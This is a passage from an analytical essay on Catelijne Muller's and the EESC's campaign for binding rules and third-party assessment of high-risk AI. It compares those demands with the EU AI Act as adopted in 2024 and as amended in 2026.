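Defenders argue that the Guidelines prepared the ground for legislation. Smuha presented them as a step towards a governance framework, and even Access Now thought their basis in fundamental rights should make the move to regulation easier. Later in 2019, BEUC (2019) responded to the Commission's plan to propose a law on AI within the first 100 days of its new mandate. The proposal came well after that, in April 2021, and Stahl and Leach point out that it refers to the expert group's work. The Guidelines may have delayed or weakened the proposal, but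 ethics did not replace law altogether, which was the outcome Metzinger feared most.

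## Muller's case for binding rules and outside assessment

Muller's organisation, ALLAI, asked for a law on AI before the Commission had proposed one. In September 2020, two months after the expert group published ALTAI, ALLAI responded to a Commission consultation on possible legislation. ALLAI's *Next phase of the European AI regulation process* proposes soft law, including voluntary labels, for low-impact AI and binding requirements for medium- or high-impact AI. A small number of exceptionally far-reaching uses would face special conditions or outright limits.

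ALLAI used "impact" to mean a system's effect on people and society, whatever technique it uses. It thought a law tied to particular techniques would leave loopholes. That is a fair worry, since a lender can reject a mortgage applicant with a simple formula as effectively as with a neural network.

ALLAI also wanted a European AI authority, and checks before, during ("ex durante") and after a system's use. It did not say in that post whether the people doing the checks should be independent of the company, but a year later the EESC said they should be.

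### The EESC's 2021 opinion

In April 2021 the Commission proposed an AI Act that would ban a few practices and allow high-risk AI systems, such as software for selecting job applicants, only if they met certain requirements. Muller was again the EESC's rapporteur. On 22 September 2021 the committee adopted the opinion she had drafted by 225 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to the German edition, the EESC's *KI-Verordnung* (2021).

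The committee called for compulsory third-party assessment of all high-risk AI. It also compared the proposed requirements with the Ethics Guidelines and found five elements missing:

- human agency
- privacy
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- explainability
- societal and environmental well-being

The Commission left two of these gaps by adopting only the oversight half of "human agency and oversight" and only the data governance half of "privacy and data governance". Muller and Schöppl later acknowledged that other laws already dealt with some of what was missing, but they thought this was not enough. Adding the five elements to the AI Act would also increase human rights protection in dealings between private parties.

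The EESC doubted that requirements would always be sufficient, because a system could meet all of them and still threaten the presumption of innocence or the right to strike. It therefore wanted the law to reserve certain decisions for humans in fields such as justice, healthcare, housing, employment and education, and to give people harmed by AI a way to complain and seek redress. It also said that employees who overrule an AI system should not have to fear demotion or dismissal for it.

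Employers form one of the committee's three groups, and only three members voted against the opinion, which suggests that few employers strongly opposed it. But members voted on the whole text, and some may have accepted third-party assessment because they supported the rest. The opinion was also advisory, so the Parliament and the member states could ignore it.

Muller's statements at the time were mostly about which decisions to leave to people. In the EESC press release *AI in Europe*, she said that "not all decisions can be reduced to ones and zeros" and asked whether Europe was ready to let AI replace human judgement in policing and the courts. Her reasons for wanting outside assessors are clearer in a paper she wrote a year later.

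### Her argument to the Bundestag

In September 2022 the digital affairs committee of the German parliament held a hearing on the AI Act and sent Muller 18 questions in advance. One was how reliable a compliance assessment is when the provider, the company that develops the system, carries it out. The answer from Muller and Schöppl runs as follows:

1. The proposal had a lot of text on third-party assessment, but among the stand-alone systems (those that count as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring) it required this only for some biometric ones. Providers would assess all the others themselves.
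2. The requirements are complex.
3. Providers who have to apply complex requirements to their own systems may reduce them to checklists, where a simple "yes" or "no" is enough.
4. The Act would then fail to promote trustworthy AI that respects fundamental rights.
5. Third parties should therefore assess all high-risk AI.

The third step is a plausible prediction, but the paper offers no evidence for it. The last step also needs more support than the paper gives it. An outside assessor faces the same complex requirements, can also just tick boxes, and is usually paid by the provider. But an assessor has less to lose than the provider if the answer is no, and someone who has never seen the system is more likely to ask for the figures behind a "yes".

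Elsewhere in the paper, Muller and Schöppl give a reason why outside assessment alone would not be enough. Bias can enter through the many choices made in designing a system, even when the data are good and a human is watching, so an assessor who checks only data quality, accuracy and oversight could pass a discriminatory system. They therefore also wanted the five missing elements in the Act, along with checks before, during and after use.

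They also proposed moving some systems from the high-risk list to the list of bans, including those that make certain decisions on hiring and dismissal. The recruitment firm in the CV example might then have had to give up its tool, depending on whether drawing up a shortlist counts as a decision.

### Does this contradict ALTAI?

At first sight it does, because the recruitment firm's column of yes answers is almost exactly what Muller warned the Bundestag about, and by her own account she had co-led the work on the list.

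ALLAI's 2020 position offers one way to reconcile voluntary assessment with binding rules, by using voluntary tools for low-impact AI and law for everything else. The dates fit this view. Muller had wanted firm European standards since 2017, and ALLAI repeated the demand within weeks of ALTAI's publication, so her support for binding rules did not come from disappointment with the list. But the expert group never restricted ALTAI to low-impact AI, and researchers have used it to assess an emergency brake and a fall detector, where a mistake could kill someone.

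It makes more sense to distinguish between looking for problems and proving that a system is acceptable. A team can use ALTAI to find weaknesses in a high-risk system and still have to convince an outsider that it has fixed them. Muller and Schöppl do not state this distinction explicitly, but their proposals fit it well. They kept the subjects ALTAI covers, but wanted to put more of the Ethics Guidelines into law and have third parties check the result.

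### The case for letting providers assess themselves

The Commission explained in the memorandum and recitals of its 2021 proposal why it preferred internal checks for most stand-alone systems, combined with strong enforcement once the systems were on the market. It said that AI regulation was at an early stage, the sector was changing quickly, and expertise in auditing AI was only starting to develop. It also said that professional certifiers knew a lot about product safety but had much less experience with risks to fundamental rights.

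Cost was another consideration. The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and verification could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Even the highest verification estimate is only about 4% of the system's value, so on these numbers cost is a fairly weak argument against outside assessment. But the same fees would be a larger share of a cheaper system's value, and a small company waiting months for an assessor would lose sales as well as pay fees.

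Providers also know their own systems best. In a 2008 decision on the marketing of products, EU lawmakers considered the manufacturer best placed to carry out the conformity assessment because it knows the design and production process in detail. According to one of the Bundestag's questions to Muller, business associations wanted the same approach for high-risk AI, with self-assessment beforehand and enforcement afterwards. Providers' knowledge is a good reason for them to do the testing, but a weaker reason for nobody else to look at the results, given the objection about marking one's own homework.

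The shortage of assessors has turned out to be a real problem. The EESC's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) recommended tying the deadlines for high-risk AI to the capacity of notified bodies, the independent assessors that national authorities approve. The committee had once backed Muller's demand for universal third-party assessment. Heiko Willems was the rapporteur this time, and the committee adopted his text unanimously. If the EU doesn't have enough assessors for the few systems that need them now, it could hardly have assessed every high-risk system from the first day.

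That is an argument for phasing in Muller's proposal rather than rejecting it. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the Commission can later extend third-party assessment to other stand-alone systems, after considering how well internal checks work and whether there are enough assessors.

### How legal self-assessment differs from ALTAI

A company that assesses itself under the AI Act must do much more than answer questions. It must verify that its quality management system meets the law, check its technical documentation against each requirement, and confirm that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking familiar from toys and appliances, and, for most stand-alone systems, registers the system in an EU database. It must keep the documentation for ten years.

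Market surveillance authorities can demand these documents, investigate the system and order the company to correct or withdraw it. Fines for breaching the main duties on high-risk AI can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A supplier of recruitment software with 100 employees and a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined up to €600,000. Giving authorities misleading information is a separate offence.

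ALTAI has no such inspections or penalties.

Legal supervision partly meets Muller's objection, since an authority may eventually read the answers and punish a false one. But it might do so only after the system has rejected thousands of applicants. The Act has no threshold for unequal shortlisting rates either. In the CV example, the supplier would have to examine its training data for bias and take measures against it, but whether a ratio of 0.6 is acceptable would still depend on standards, discrimination law and somebody's judgement.

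### What the adopted AI Act took from her demands

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and it entered into force that August. The table compares the main demands of Muller and the EESC with the final law.

| Demand | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Third-party assessment of all high-risk AI | Some biometric systems, and products for which other EU law provides for it (Article 43) |
| The five missing elements of the Ethics Guidelines | No separate requirements, though some related duties; the Guidelines remain voluntary (recital 27 and Article 95) |
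| Certain decisions kept for humans | Human oversight and several bans, but no general list of reserved decisions |
| Complaints and redress | Complaints to an authority (Article 85) and a right to an explanation (Article 86), but no new right to compensation |
| No social scoring by private organisations | Banned, as for public authorities (Article 5) |

Muller lost most clearly on third-party assessment. Providers of stand-alone systems for recruitment, education, credit scoring and policing carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Even a provider of biometric systems can choose internal checks if it has fully applied the relevant European standards.

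Lawmakers added another kind of self-assessment during the negotiations. Article 6 allows a provider to decide that its system is not high-risk even if the system is on the list of high-risk uses, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this decision and register the system. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a tool that scores applicants from their CVs would normally remain high-risk.

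Article 27 of the AI Act makes a version of ALTAI's opening step compulsory. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI for certain purposes must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system, and notify an authority of the results. This requirement does not apply to ordinary private employers or recruitment firms.

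Muller had more success on the rights of people affected by AI. In 2022, Muller and Schöppl objected that the proposal did not define these people or give them a right to an explanation or to complain. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can now ask the firm that used the tool to explain the tool's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. But the applicant might not learn how the tool's shortlisting rates for men and women compare, which is what she would most need to know to show discrimination.

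Recital 27 lists the seven requirements of the Ethics Guidelines as non-binding principles and encourages their use in best practices and standards. Article 95 provides for voluntary codes of conduct that can draw on the Guidelines. Some of the five elements became part of binding rules, such as the duty to examine data for bias, so calling them "missing" was an overstatement by 2024. Environmental well-being remained largely voluntary for high-risk systems.

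### The 2026 amendments

Lawmakers changed the high-risk rules before they began to apply. The Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the final text as Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026. It entered into force three days later (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026)).

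The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets these dates:

- The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities and conformity assessment. They also clarified that a company that sells the first unit of a model before the new date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives a supplier of CV-screening software, for example, a good reason to launch before December 2027 and avoid significant design changes.

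The amendments do not extend third-party assessment in the way Muller had asked. Among stand-alone systems, it still applies only to biometrics. For AI in products, the European Parliament and Council made clear that a manufacturer does not need an outside assessor merely because its product contains a high-risk safety component. If the law on that product allows assessment without a third party, the manufacturer can choose this option as long as it applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements.

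Machinery has moved to a separate regime, in which the Commission is to write equivalent requirements into the law on machines. Muller and Schöppl criticised this approach in 2022, when the proposal treated cars, aircraft, ships and trains in a similar way. They feared that AI in those sectors would escape the Act until somebody amended the sectoral rules. For machinery, lawmakers have at least given the Commission a deadline of August 2028.

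Organisations can now reuse relevant parts of their existing data protection assessments in their fundamental rights assessments, which saves duplicate work. The EU's AI Office must still produce a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool, to help them with the fundamental rights assessments. This sounds a lot like ALTAI, and it could become another yes-or-no list, depending on how the Office writes it.

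Some of the changes make the law stricter. Lawmakers banned AI systems intended for generating sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and gave the AI Office more power over systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can inspect premises and impose fines. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the Office is responsible for the assessment and has a notified body carry it out.

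Industry had asked for more time. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) called the amendments a necessary pause and pressed for real simplification. The *Position Paper* (2026) of eco, the German internet association, welcomed the longer deadlines but found them insufficient. *AI Omnibus deal* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, urged lawmakers to reject what it saw as deregulation presented as simplification. The EESC welcomed less red tape but warned against lower safeguards.

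### Muller on the Advisory Forum

On 3 June 2026 the Commission presented the members of the AI Act Advisory Forum, including Muller. The forum brings together people from academia, civil society and industry to advise on how to apply the law. The negotiators had agreed on the amendments in May, but the Parliament had not yet voted. In the announcement by ALLAI (2026), Muller said, "This is the worst time to loosen the reins." ALLAI called the Act a solid framework for new developments such as AI agents, provided that authorities enforce it effectively, and warned that the simplification could jeopardise this.

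Her warning is most convincing about the delay, which leaves people without the high-risk protections for another sixteen months, or longer if a company keeps selling an old design. It applies less to third-party assessment, because the 2024 Act already required little of it.

Muller does not appear to have commented publicly on the final text since then. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the forum held its second meeting on 16 November and elected two co-chairs, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata.

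The forum's remit includes technical standards, through which Muller may be able to do most about self-assessment. Providers who assess themselves will largely measure their systems against these standards. In 2022, Muller and Schöppl complained that industry dominates the bodies that write them, because other groups lack access or cannot afford to take part. A standard that required providers to report shortlisting rates for men and women, for example, would make it much harder to pass a self-assessment by just answering "yes".
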